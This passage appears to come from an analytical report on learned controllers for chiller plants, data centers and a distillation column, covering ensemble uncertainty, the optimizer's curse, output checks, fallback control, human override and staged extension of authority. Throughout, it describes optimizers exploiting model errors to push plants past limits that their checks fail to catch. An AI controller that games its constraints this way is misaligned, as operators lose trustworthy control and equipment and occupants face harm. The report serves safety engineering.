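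More networks may not solve the problem. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) built ensembles of 100 models in four ways to predict the energy of carbon crystals. As they stretched or compressed the crystals beyond the training data, disagreement among the models at first rose more slowly than the error, then leveled off or even fell while the error kept growing.

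They also found that resampling the training data, the method in DeepMind's patent, often gave overconfident predictions even for familiar crystals. They think this is probably because successive snapshots from a simulation are so similar that the resampled datasets barely differ. Plant readings five minutes apart are often similar too.

Some evidence supports ensembles. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) used five networks to predict how fast the plasma in a fusion device becomes unstable. The prediction error rose steadily with the networks' disagreement. Their uncertainty ranges also widened under unfamiliar conditions, though not enough in the most extreme cases. Such an ensemble ranks predictions correctly by risk but understates the risk of the worst ones. That may be enough to choose between A and C on power use, but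 a filter with a fixed limit also requires a margin of the right size.

The size of σ can depend on arbitrary choices. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this for linear models with more coefficients than records. Outside the data, these models disagree only because of their random starting weights, so doubling the scale of those weights doubles σ without any change in what is known about the plant. BCOOLER's networks weren't linear, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but it is still a good reason to compare σ with real errors before relying on a margin of exactly one σ.

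*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. Engineers have to test whether disagreement rises for unfamiliar inputs, because it isn't calculated by comparing them directly with the training inputs. Luo and colleagues don't report such a test for BCOOLER.

### Changes in the plant and ordinary variation

Even an ensemble that handles new actions well can miss a change in the plant. If a technician had removed the 2°F sensor offset that BCOOLER had learned to correct for, the networks would still have predicted the next morning that a 47°F setpoint gives water at 45°F, and σ would have been small because the records contained examples of that.

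In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) created a comparable situation with a simulated robot that pushes a block. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual size, but the networks' disagreement fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, increased disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did. The networks had learned to ignore how the block moved from one image to the next, much as BCOOLER's early models ignored the actions, so they had no information about the floor that could make their predictions differ.

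The experiment used only three networks and one task. While the physics stayed the same, disagreement among the networks was a fairly good guide to which one-step predictions would be worst. Unlike disagreement, the gap between each prediction and the next observation responded to the slippery floor, roughly doubling. A controller can measure that gap only after it has acted, so it can't use the gap to reject the first bad action.

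σ also leaves out the random disturbances that cause violations even with a perfect model. BCOOLER's networks learned by minimizing squared error, which trains them to predict the average outcome, so with enough data they agree on that average and σ approaches zero. If the networks agree on 44.9°F and the real temperature varies with a standard deviation of 0.4°F, the water will exceed 45°F about 40% of the time. Engineers can train each network to predict the scatter as well, but BCOOLER's 25 outputs didn't include it.

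### Whether one standard deviation is enough

Suppose σ correctly measures the size of the prediction error and the errors follow a bell curve. An action that an engineer picks in advance, with μ + σ exactly at the limit, then has a 16% chance of breaking the limit. That may be tolerable in a building where small violations are acceptable. But BCOOLER searches through 100,000 actions, which gives it many chances to find one that looks better than it is because of a prediction error.

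Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are equally good and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general formula, σ*m*ₙ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. This maximum is about 1.5 for ten options, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. For 100,000 it is about 4.4, so if all of BCOOLER's candidates had independent errors, the most favorable error would be about 4.4σ.

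Suppose 100,000 actions would each produce water at 46°F, which is 1°F over the limit, and σ is 0.5°F for each. Without a margin, about 2,300 of them would pass the filter because the model's errors would make the water seem at least 1°F cooler. With α = 1, about 135 would still pass. That is 94% fewer, but choosing any one of them would break the limit.

If 100,000 actions would each put the temperature just above the limit, α would have to be about 4.4 to reject even the one whose temperature the model underestimates most. The margin would then be 2.2°F, and the controller could use only actions with a predicted temperature of 42.8°F or less. Since colder water takes more energy to produce, much of the saving might disappear.

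However, real errors aren't independent. Two candidates that differ only in whether a chiller setpoint is 44.0 or 44.5°F give the networks almost the same inputs. A network's predictions usually change smoothly, so its errors for the two are also almost the same, and the second candidate adds hardly any new chance of a lucky error. This overlap is greatest near the current setting, where BCOOLER's search concentrated its candidates.

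If the errors followed a bell curve and every pair had the same correlation ρ, the factor of 4.4 would shrink to 4.4 × √(1 − ρ). That is 3.1 for a correlation of 0.5, 1.4 for 0.9 and 1.0 for 0.95. A margin of one σ could therefore offset the effect of the search if the correlation were about 0.95. But Luo and colleagues don't report the correlations, and the number of candidates doesn't determine them. The correlations may be very high between neighboring setpoints and much lower between running two pumps and running three.

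General results don't supply the missing number either. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) studies how much the best of many noisy scores overstates the winner's quality. When people choose between AI models, the winner's score is much less inflated if all the candidates are tested on the same questions than if each gets its own. BCOOLER's candidate actions similarly share the same ten networks and sensor readings. But the paper proves that the largest possible bias for errors with no negative correlations is about 1.4 times the largest for independent errors with the same total variance, so positive correlation alone doesn't guarantee a smaller bias.

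Correlation also makes a systematic error easier for the search to find. If the networks misjudge every setpoint above 46°F when only one chiller is running, thousands of candidates share that error, and the search will almost certainly try some of them. A larger α helps only if the networks disagree about those candidates.

### Setting the margin from measured errors

Engineers can choose the margin by measuring how large the errors are relative to σ. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, tested this idea on a simulated chemical reactor whose product flow had to be at least 50. They first tried ensembles of 5 to 50 models and accepted a design only if 90% of the models predicted enough flow. They wanted at least 90% of the chosen designs to meet the requirement in the full simulation. Most of the ensembles fell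 short, and only the neural network ensembles came close.

In their own method, they set aside 200 of the 1,000 records and divided the prediction error on each by an uncertainty estimate from a second model. They then chose a multiplier at least as large as 90% of these ratios, which amounts to calculating BCOOLER's α from data. The resulting designs met the 90% target with every type of model they tried, but the quantity being optimized was about 7% worse.

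The guarantee assumes that the search doesn't favor designs for which the margin is too small. Constraint exploitation means favoring such designs. Ovalle and colleagues found that the assumption held approximately in their simulations, but a plant controller that moves into new conditions could violate it.

Engineers could have calibrated α more directly from BCOOLER's own log. Sensors measure the real outcome *c* after each decision, so engineers can calculate (*c* − μ)/σ for the action the controller chose. A full day gives 288 of these ratios, which already include the effect of the search because the search selected every action in the log. If 5% of the ratios were above 2.5, an α of 2.5 would be a reasonable starting point for keeping violations near 5%. Engineers would have to recalculate the ratios after changing α, since the controller would then choose different actions. Luo and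 colleagues give α as 1 but don't explain how they chose it.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Another approach is to compare the plant's current condition directly with the training data. A 2021 document by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes requires this of the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system at Kawasaki. The system must indicate whether the plant is operating inside or outside its training range, and must output "this is an unknown field" when the plant is outside it. The developers must also limit how often the system wrongly reports that conditions are within the range.

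Such a detector could flag unfamiliar conditions even when ten networks all give the same wrong answer, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between them. But it needs a careful definition of the trained range. Checking each sensor against its past minimum and maximum would miss holes like those Schweidtmann and colleagues found in the sulfur recovery unit's records. Measuring the distance to the nearest past records would catch more of them.

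The requirement refers to the plant's present operating zone, not the proposed action. In the 49°F plant, the weather, load and temperatures could all be ordinary when the controller first tries 49°F. A detector that checked only the plant's condition wouldn't flag the change, so it would have to check the setpoint too. Even then, it would miss a recalibrated sensor if the new readings resembled old ones.

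Limiting false reassurance addresses the more dangerous mistake. If the plant were outside the trained range 2% of the time and the detector missed one such case in ten, the operators would have false reassurance for about three minutes a day. But a detector that always reported an unknown field would never give false reassurance, and nobody could use it. A practical specification therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, and the council's document doesn't list one for this output.

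The document presents all this as a design requirement and reports no measurements. It doesn't specify the permitted error rate, the detection method or what the controller should do after reporting an unknown field. The later accounts of the Kawasaki system give no error rate for the detector either.

For Yokogawa's distillation column, the same document requires a certain level of accuracy under various conditions but doesn't require a warning about unfamiliar ones. No published account of the column describes a rule that rejects actions because of uncertainty. BCOOLER's rule wouldn't work directly on the column, because the column's policy makes no forecast to compare with a limit.

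Engineers could train several policies and check whether they output similar valve positions. They might also flag readings unlike any from training by using the kernel in FKDPP, which already measures how similar two situations are. Yokogawa hasn't reported doing either.

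## Independent checks, fallback control and human override

A wrong prediction can pass every test that relies on the learned model, because all the networks in an ensemble may make the same mistake. Yokogawa's distillation column controller makes no predictions to test. Both designs therefore need protection that still works when the model is wrong. Engineers often call any such protection a safety layer, though different kinds fail in different ways.

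### Output checks, independent safety systems and people

Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) separates three of them:

- An output check monitors what the learned component proposes, and limits or overwrites it when it leaves a set range or conflicts with another system. (The council's term is "external safety mechanism".)
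- An independent safety system keeps the equipment safe whatever the learned system's inputs, processing and outputs are. Interlocks and alarm systems are the council's examples.
- A person confirms the output before it takes effect, or treats it as one piece of information among others.

In the plant where the controller chose a setpoint of 49°F, an output check could lower the setpoint to 46°F before it reaches the chiller. An independent safety system might have its own thermometer and start a standby chiller when the water reaches 50°F, whichever controller is running. An operator might also refuse to enter the 49°F setpoint.

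An output check won't catch a bad command that looks normal, and an independent safety system acts only after something has gone wrong in the plant. A person can intervene at either point, but only if they are paying attention.

The council requires that engineers be able to assess an output check with established methods for safety equipment, which in practice rules out a second neural network. It also considers it too difficult, for now, to make a system more reliable by combining several learned components. An ensemble therefore counts as a single component, as BCOOLER's ten networks would.

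### How reliable the learned part has to be

Safety engineers rate a protective function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). A rarely used SIL 1 function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. The council forbids engineers from using a learned component for any function rated SIL 2 or higher.

Within that limit, it defines four levels of "risk avoidance" for the learned component: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. Level 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower levels subdivide the cases that need no SIL. A higher level requires more of the developers, such as collecting more varied training data. Level 0 requires only ordinary quality control.

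For simple cases, engineers can read the level from a table:

| Worst expected result of a misjudgment | Output acts directly | A person confirms it first | Output only informs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of at least ¥100 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing medical care, or at least ¥10 million | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
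| Scratches, or less than ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| The same, if the people at risk could easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A "full assessment" requires engineers either to work out the safety integrity level (SIL) for the whole safety system or to redesign that system. If the assessment assigns SIL 2 or higher to the learned component, they must redesign it.

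A continuous output check lowers the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. An independent safety system can lower it much further, because it reduces the harm a misjudgment can do and so moves the case down the table. If that system rules out injuries and direct damage, the level can be 0 even when the learned component controls the plant directly.

The table has no column for systems that a person watches and can stop with a button. On a literal reading, such a system belongs in the "acts directly" column, because nobody confirms each output.

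The table also assumes that misjudgments are frequent, which suits an optimizer. Ratings like SIL 1 for rarely needed functions don't assume this. Suppose a shutdown function fails 1 in 50 times that it is needed. If the plant needs it once a year, the function lets through one dangerous event in about 50 years. If an optimizer exploits a modeling error that pushes the plant to the same limit every day, and failures are independent, the function lets through about seven a year. A safeguard designed for occasional accidents may therefore be inadequate for a controller that keeps returning to the same bad action.

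### Guidance on optimizing a plant

Chapter 3.3.5 of the council's guidelines applies the scheme to software that optimizes a plant's operation, using an example in which the software suggests settings and an operator decides whether to use them. An output check monitors for dangerous equipment conditions, and the plant keeps its existing alarms and emergency shutdown. With these safeguards, the council assigns the learned component no SIL and a level between 0 and 0.2. It adds that developers don't have to minimize the rate of dangerous suggestions, because the check and the operator would stop them.

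This is reasonable if the other protections are sound, but it relies almost entirely on them. The council warns that the example doesn't determine the level for every similar system.

The chapter also comes close to describing constraint exploitation when it warns that pursuing the optimization target to the limit may make operation less stable. It recommends measures such as restricting the range of the software's output. An optimizer tends to end up operating near the equipment's upper limits. The chapter notes that plant measurements alone rarely cover this region, so developers need a simulator for it and must verify that simulator thoroughly.

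When the Liaison Council summarized its assessment of the distillation column in 2021, operators still decided whether to use the controller's suggestions. In January 2022 the controller began to move the valves itself. For a misjudgment that could cost less than ¥10 million, this change would raise the requirement from level 0.1 to a full assessment, unless the column's interlocks already kept the damage insignificant. Yokogawa reports that JSR evaluated the control system's safety and considered what safety systems it would need, but gives no level for either arrangement.

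Newer guidance addresses similar problems for all industries. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, has a section on detecting when to switch away from a learned component, as fallback control requires. Another section covers a supervision function that keeps a system within safe limits, much like an output check. The report also lists redundancy and ensembles among its topics, whereas the Japanese council gives them no credit. According to the certification company Nemko, the report sets no mandatory requirements.

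A more formal specification, TS 22440, is being developed in parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on a draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed in April 2026. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, the guidance will include using conventional safety functions around a system that contains AI. BSI also lists security threats, which the Japanese guidelines leave out and which matter for a controller that sends commands from the cloud. Google's 2018 system, BCOOLER's tests and the column's 35-day run all came before the 2024 report, so none could have followed it.

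### Google's eight mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for the 2018 data-center controller. They describe most of them in a single sentence each.

| Mechanism | What it does | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Discards low-confidence actions | Before a command |
| Two-layer verification | Checks commands in the cloud and on site | Before a command |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact | Throughout |
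| Continuous monitoring | Watches for violated constraints | After a command |
| Automatic failover | Puts the plant in a neutral state after a violation | After a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during failover | During the handover |
| Backup rules | Run the plant without the learned controller | After the handover |
| Human override | Lets operators supersede any AI action | At any time |

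Only uncertainty estimation and two-layer verification automatically stop a bad command before it reaches the equipment, so they can prevent constraint exploitation. Monitoring, failover and the backup rules limit the damage, because failover begins only after the plant has violated a constraint.

In the two-layer verification, the cloud software checks each command against a list of limits defined by the data center's operators, and the local control system then checks it against its own list. The local check can catch a bug in the cloud software, a command garbled in transit or a limit that was updated in only one of the lists. But if both lists allow setpoints up to 52°F, a setpoint of 49°F passes both checks even if a model error produced it. To catch it, the local system would need a tighter limit or its own prediction of the water temperature, and Gamble and Gao mention neither.

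The value of a second check depends on how often it fails together with the first. Suppose each check misses 1 bad command in 100. If the misses are unrelated, 1 bad command in 10,000 gets past both. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as an operator entering the same wrong limit for both checks, about 1 in 900 gets past both.

The smooth transfer prevents sudden changes when the fallback controller takes over. If the learned controller holds a valve at 40% while an idle PID loop keeps adding up deviations it can't correct, the loop might open the valve to 90% as soon as it takes over. Engineers usually avoid this jump by resetting the accumulated sum so that the loop's first output matches the valve's current position. The fallback controller might also lower a setpoint from 49 to 44°F over ten minutes, because a drop in one step could make the chillers surge.

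A slower handover prolongs the violation when the plant is already over a limit. Gamble and Gao don't explain how Google balanced gentleness against a quick return within limits, and they don't define the "neutral state" or say how it relates to the on-site rules that normally take over.

### How BCOOLER lost control and got it back

Luo and colleagues report that Trane's conventional controller ran each building by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant followed them only after the operator of the building's control system flipped a switch.

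BCOOLER was automatically removed from control if it violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if a bug or conflicting constraints kept it from producing an action. The researchers and Trane could also switch it off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to switch BCOOLER back on before it could resume control. The paper is unclear about whether Trane also had to do this after an automatic removal.

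A tolerance sensibly prevents a gust of warm air from ending the experiment, but it also lets small violations continue. If the tolerance in the 49°F plant were 0.5°F, a setpoint of 49°F would trigger removal, because the water would reach 49.4°F. But the controller could hold a setpoint of 48°F all day without being removed, because the water would stay at 48.4°F. Luo and colleagues don't give the tolerances or the number of removals.

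Switching the controller off also leaves the modeling error in place. If an operator switched it back on an hour later, in the same weather and with the same model, it would choose 49°F again. Requiring a person to switch it back on therefore helps, provided that person first finds out why it was switched off.

The building's control system also had its own safety checks, which could modify BCOOLER's commands before they reached the equipment. Such a check can introduce a new error into the model. Suppose it lowers a setpoint from 49°F to 46°F and the water settles at 46.4°F. If the training data record BCOOLER's original command, the model learns that a setpoint of 49°F gives water at 46.4°F, which is less accurate than its original prediction. Recording the command that the equipment received avoids this. Luo and colleagues don't say which command they recorded.

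### The protections around the distillation column

The column's existing protections stayed in place during the test, and Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". According to Yokogawa, the plant's DCS ran the process and its interlocks, and worked together with emergency shutoff devices and fire protection. The two companies also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Control Global adds that the DCS alarms stayed active and that operators could stop the controller and return to conventional operation.

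This arrangement protects well against accidents, because emergency shutdown doesn't depend on whether the simulator predicted the liquid level correctly. It protects less well against poor operation, because the interlocks Yokogawa describes block startup until certain conditions hold and wouldn't stop a running controller from letting the level drift. The DCS has other interlocking functions, and some of them may act while the column runs.

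Even alarms and automatic shutdowns may act late. Suppose the controller aims for a level of 50%, an alarm sounds at 30% and the column shuts down at 10%. If a simulator error led the policy to hold the level at 40%, neither would be triggered, although the product might already be less pure. Somebody would have to notice the problem from the product tests or the trend on the screen.

The published accounts don't specify whether the alarms and interlocks used different sensors from the controller. Emergency shutdown systems usually have their own sensors and valves, but an ordinary DCS alarm often uses the same sensor as the controller.

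At Kawasaki, where the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system also acts directly on the plant, the interlocks and safety valves likewise stayed in place. According to the Liaison Council, one performance goal for that system is to bring the number of DCS alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. Fewer alarms usually mean a steadier plant. But if the optimizer treats the alarm threshold as a constraint, it may run the plant just below it. The alarm would then give operators less time to respond than it used to.

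### When the check and the controller read the same bad sensor

BCOOLER's miscalibrated sensors are a good test of independence. Its 47°F chiller setpoint, which brought the main supply sensor to the 45°F limit, was safe only if the chiller's sensor was the faulty one. The same readings would appear if the main sensor were wrong:

| | Chiller sensor reads 2°F too high | Main sensor reads 2°F too low |
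|---|---|---|
| Chiller setpoint and sensor reading | 47°F | 47°F |
| Main sensor reading | 45°F | 45°F |
| True water temperature | 45°F | 47°F |
| Check against the 45°F limit, using the main sensor | Passes | Passes |
| Same check, using a separate accurate sensor | Passes | Fails |

The building's test for whether the water had broken its limit relied on the main sensor, so the rule that removed BCOOLER presumably did too. If that sensor was wrong, the model, the check on predicted outcomes and the removal rule would all have used the wrong temperature. A second copy of the check on another computer wouldn't have helped, because it would have received the same 45°F reading.

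A conventional controller that keeps the chiller at 45°F is less exposed to sensor faults. If the main sensor reads 2°F too low, this controller still delivers water at 45°F, although the main sensor shows 43°F. BCOOLER uses all of the apparent 2°F of room to save energy, so the water ends up above the limit. If the main sensor read 2°F too high, BCOOLER would make the water colder than necessary, which wastes energy but stays within the limit. As with model errors, the search turns a sensor fault into a violation when the fault makes the water seem further within the limit than it is.

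A second thermometer on the main pipe would show that the two readings differed, but not which instrument was wrong. Three would allow a majority vote. The plants' existing sensors already provided some of the evidence needed, since Luo and colleagues compared each chiller's sensor with the main one when only that chiller was running. If one chiller's reading differs from the main sensor's and the others match it, the fault is probably in that chiller. If every chiller reads 2°F higher than the main sensor, the main sensor is more likely to be wrong.

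This comparison still takes judgment because the sensors measure the water at slightly different places, so their readings can differ a little even when all of them are accurate. The recalibration of the chillers' sensors fits Luo and colleagues' assumption that the main sensor was correct, but they don't report testing the main sensor against an outside reference.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

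A check can enforce only the limits on its list, and the list may be incomplete. Humidity is a plausible omission. A building's cooling system also dries the air, but it removes less moisture when its water is warmer. If the list limited air temperature but not humidity, a controller could save energy by using warmer water and more airflow, which would keep every room at the right temperature but leave the building damp. Neither the cloud check, the local check nor the removal rule would detect the problem.

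The best argument for human override is that a person can recognize unacceptable situations that the automatic protections don't cover. BCOOLER's facility managers struggled to write down their constraints but could easily tell when a situation was unacceptable. This argument holds even if the operator is slower and less consistent than a computer.

However, an override helps only if the operator notices the problem. The dampness might not appear on any screen, and the operator might learn of it only from complaints the following week, after the controller had made about 2,000 more decisions. Regularly comparing the controller's choices with those of the conventional controller, as the BCOOLER team did, gives people a reason to look before anyone complains.

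### Whether the fallback can recover in time

Switching to conventional control helps only if the conventional controller can recover the plant from the state the learned controller leaves it in. Engineers have mostly seen the conventional controller work from states it produced itself. A learned controller may hand over a plant with warm water and only one chiller running on a hot afternoon, which the old rules would never have produced. If a two-hour limit on switching chillers also applies to the fallback, the fallback can't start a second chiller immediately.

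Sometimes it is too late for any controller to prevent a violation, so switching controllers does not help. In the delayed system that Lu and colleagues constructed, the constrained quantity could still be within its limit when a violation had already become unavoidable.

Switching from BCOOLER back to the conventional rules might not prevent constraint violations, because Trane's controller violated the listed constraints at a rate comparable to BCOOLER's.

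Delay is another problem. Suppose that after the controller chooses 49°F, the water in the invented plant warms by 0.1°F per minute, from 46.4°F to a final 49.4°F. The monitoring system reads the temperature every five minutes and removes the controller if the reading is 48.5°F or above. A colder setpoint takes ten minutes to affect the water.

| Minute | Event | Water (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The water begins to warm | 46.4 |
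| 16 | It passes the limit | 48.0 |
| 25 | A reading triggers the fallback | 48.9 |
| 30 | The water reaches its peak | 49.4 |
| 35 | The colder setpoint begins to take effect | 49.4 |
| 49 | The water returns to the limit, if it cools as fast as it warmed | 48.0 |

The fallback ends the violation after 33 minutes but doesn't lower the peak water temperature. Reading the sensor every second wouldn't lower it either, because the colder setpoint would still take effect a minute too late.

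To prevent the violation, the system would have to switch by 46.5°F, since the water can warm by another 0.5°F before the next reading and by 1°F during the delay. But this trigger would also rule out the best safe setpoint, 47°F, which gives water at 47.4°F. A trigger based on how fast the water is warming could work better, though it needs at least a simple model of the plant, preferably one that engineers developed separately from the controller's.

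The fallback for the distillation column is largely an operator, who has to go back to adjusting the two valves by hand if the controller is stopped, possibly during the same sudden rain or snow that caused the trouble. Yokogawa says one benefit of the controller is that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators to control the column manually around the clock. But the fallback gets weaker if those operators retire or lose practice. The published accounts mention a plan for AI malfunctions, but not whether operators still practice running the column by hand.

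## Extending the controller's authority in stages

Engineers can give a learned controller limited authority over a plant, check the results and then give it more. Its authority has three parts that they can extend separately: approval, range and exposure. Approval is who must agree to a command before it reaches the equipment. In advisory mode, the controller proposes actions and a person decides whether to enter them, while in direct control its commands reach the plant without a person approving each one. Range is how many valves or settings the controller may change, and by how much. Exposure is how long it runs, and in what weather, at what load and with what raw materials.

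The deployments combined different limits on the controller's authority. At Kawasaki, the ENEOS and Preferred Networks system went from a two-day trial to continuous operation, while the number of valves it moved fell from twelve to nine. Google's server-floor controller moved fans and valves without approval from the start, but only within a range taken from the floor's history. BCOOLER alternated daily with the conventional controller to allow a fair comparison, and this schedule also prevented it from exploiting a model error for more than a day at a time.

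Each increase in authority lets the optimizer reach situations where nobody has compared its model with the plant. If engineers make one increase at a time, they know which one to reverse if a problem follows.

### From simulator to routine use at Yokkaichi

Yokogawa's distillation column has the best-documented sequence of stages.

| Stage | When | Who set the real valves | Reported test |
|---|---|---|---|
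| Training in a simulator | After August 2020 | Operators | None reported |
| Replay of a year of plant records | Not dated | Operators | Stable control, sensible response to past problems |
| Engineers' review | Not dated | Operators | Explainable behavior and a clear energy benefit, or back to training |
| Hand entry | About six months | Operators, using proposals they accepted | Product within specification, veteran operators satisfied |
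| First direct control | January 17 to February 21, 2022 | Controller | At least 30 days under AI control |
| Revised version | From April 2022 | Controller | Stable operation through the seasons |
| Routine use | From March 2023 | Controller | None reported |

Direct control was the aim from early on. METI's *スマート保安事例集*, a casebook of industrial safety projects from Japan's economy ministry, lists the same order: a safety evaluation, then operation on the real plant with the controller's outputs as reference values, and finally automatic control. The project team also built one system to monitor the process and another to measure the controller's effect, which would give engineers data for judging each stage.

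Chemical Processing reports that the run had a 30-day target and had to take place just before a scheduled maintenance shutdown. It ended on its 35th day because the shutdown had arrived. A fixed end date is a sensible way to limit the risk of a first attempt. Hiroaki Kanokogi, who heads the subsidiary Yokogawa Digital, says in Manufacturing Leadership Council's *Yokogawa’s Autonomous Ambition* that Yokogawa had earlier tried AI control on smaller systems, such as the air conditioning of one of its own factories.

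The two companies judged the results themselves. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi says the companies checked the model against the Japanese government's reliability guidelines. According to Yokogawa's customer story, the two managers who set up the project, one from each company, had earlier served together on the committee that wrote guidelines of this kind. They presumably knew the requirements well, but they were not outsiders. Still, JSR had a strong reason to be strict, because it would have borne the cost of a bad batch.

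*Hydrocarbon Processing* and *Chemical Processing* both outline Yokogawa's general method without mentioning hand entry. In their outlines, a model that passes its checks on past and live data then controls the plant once the safety systems are in order. A plant that followed these outlines exactly would skip hand entry, the only stage in which the controller's choices affect real equipment while a person can still refuse each one.

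### The operators' phone calls

Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told Control Global that the six months of hand entry reduced the risk and helped operators "understand and trust the model". But in Yokogawa's customer story, a member of the plant's staff recalls getting several calls from operators during the 35 days of direct control, asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of.

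The controller probably still surprised the callers after six months partly because hand entry changes what it can do. The plant's staff say that the controller can operate the two valves at the same time, which a person can't. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes also lists, among the project's aims, automatic operation "in more detail" than manual operation. Simultaneous or very frequent moves may therefore have reached the column for the first time in January 2022. The callers may also have worked few shifts during the review, or found a strange move more worrying when nobody had approved it.

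Operators could stop the controller, but several called to ask first. The 30-day target may have added some pressure to keep it running. If the 30 days had to be consecutive, which Chemical Processing doesn't specify, stopping it on any day from the sixth to the thirtieth would have failed the test, because too few days remained before the shutdown for another 30-day run. But Kanokogi says the team had expected that some human intervention might be necessary, so a stop would not have been a scandal.

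The customer story doesn't record what the callers were told. Sakura reports that nobody took over manually during the run, so the controller evidently stayed on. That turned out well, but a call takes time, and the person answering can't see the screen. A written rule would let operators decide without calling. For example, they might stop the controller whenever the liquid level is more than 5% from its target.

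The staff now say they are comfortable with the controller and learn from moves no human would think of. They put its reliability at "100%". Their comfort probably makes the plant easier to run, but operators who are used to strange moves are less likely to question one that comes from an error in the simulator.

### What advisory operation can show

Advisory operation readily exposes crude faults. If the software confuses "percent open" with "percent closed", an operator will notice within the hour. Advisory operation also tests the controller's ordinary choices on the real plant and shows whether the column responds roughly as the simulator predicted.

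Hand entry is a poor test of constraint exploitation, because operators tend to refuse odd proposals and a proposal that exploits a model error often looks odd. The odd proposals they do enter are the ones that worry them least. As an invented example, suppose the column's controller made a proposal every 15 minutes, 1% of its proposals looked odd, and operators entered one in five of the odd ones. In six months it would make about 17,500 proposals, of which 175 would be odd and 35 of those would be entered. Under direct control at the same rate, it would make 3,360 moves in 35 days, and all of the roughly 34 odd ones would reach the column. Five weeks of direct control would therefore test about as many odd moves as six months of hand entry.

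Refusing a proposal also changes the states the controller encounters next. If an error in the simulator makes a low liquid level look harmless, the controller might propose a dozen small valve moves that together would lower the level from 50% to 40%. Each move looks reasonable, but at 46% an operator becomes uneasy, ignores the next proposal and brings the level back up. The controller then continues from a normal state, and the reviewers never see that it would have let the level fall to 40%.

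Operators may also reject fewer proposals than this argument assumes. METI's casebook gives an expected saving of about 70 person-days of work a year from automating the column's valves. That is just under a minute per adjustment, assuming one adjustment every 15 minutes and eight-hour working days. In a minute, an operator can enter a number but can hardly work out what is wrong with an unfamiliar one. After a few thousand good proposals, many people would enter the next one without much thought. More of the controller's unusual moves would then be tried on the plant, with less of the protection that was supposed to justify advisory operation.

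A defender of the advisory stage can reply that refused proposals are also evidence. If operators refuse many proposals on rainy nights, the simulator may be wrong about how rain cools the column, and the engineers learn this without producing a bad batch. They can run a refused proposal in the simulator to find out why the policy chose it. If its predicted advantage depends on a heat-transfer coefficient nobody has measured, they can measure it. They can also try a milder version on the real column, such as opening a valve to 52% when the policy proposed 60%.

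I think this reply is correct but incomplete. A refusal records an operator's opinion of a move, so we still don't know how the column would have responded to it.

 

A proposal could also be odd without being dangerous. The controller uses about 40% less steam than the operators did, so it must be doing something they didn't do. Retraining it until every proposal looked familiar would probably have removed much of that saving. Yokogawa and Sakura don't say in their accounts how many proposals the operators refused or what the engineers did with the refused ones.

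Advisory operation leaves the controller's unusual moves mostly untested, so the risk of constraint exploitation is highest in the first weeks of direct control. The best time to narrow the controller's range is therefore when it starts acting without human approval.

### Google's move from advice to direct control

Google narrowed the range at that point. Its operators had asked for the controller to act directly, to spare them the manual work, which suggests that they trusted its recommendations. The request is weaker evidence that the recommendations were safe without operators screening them, because the operators had only seen the results of those they carried out.

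Gamble and Gao don't say whether each data center had its own advisory period before direct control. They also give no date for the planned widening of the limits and describe no test the controller would have to pass first.

The choice of test matters because good performance within narrow limits is weak evidence of good performance outside them. In the 49°F plant, a controller capped at a setpoint of 46°F could run for a year without a violation even though its model was wrong above 46°F. If engineers then raised the cap to 50°F in one step, the search would choose 49°F and break the 48°F limit. If they raised it to 47°F instead, the water would reach 47.4°F when the model had predicted 46.9°F. The water would still be within the limit, and the engineers would know from the half-degree gap to correct the model before raising the cap further.

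Under direct control, the controller also surprised operators with behavior that had not been vetted during any advisory stage, such as the unusually cold water in winter. Colder water is further from a maximum temperature limit. If the controller had made the water unexpectedly warm instead, stopping it would have depended on the narrower range and the automatic checks.

### A winter trial and a summer plant

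The controller ran the column directly for 35 days, all in January and February, at the cold end of the 40°C range that Yokogawa reported for the full year. In summer, a column loses less heat to the air, so the same valve position boils more liquid. If the simulator had modeled this effect incorrectly, a winter trial would not have revealed the error.

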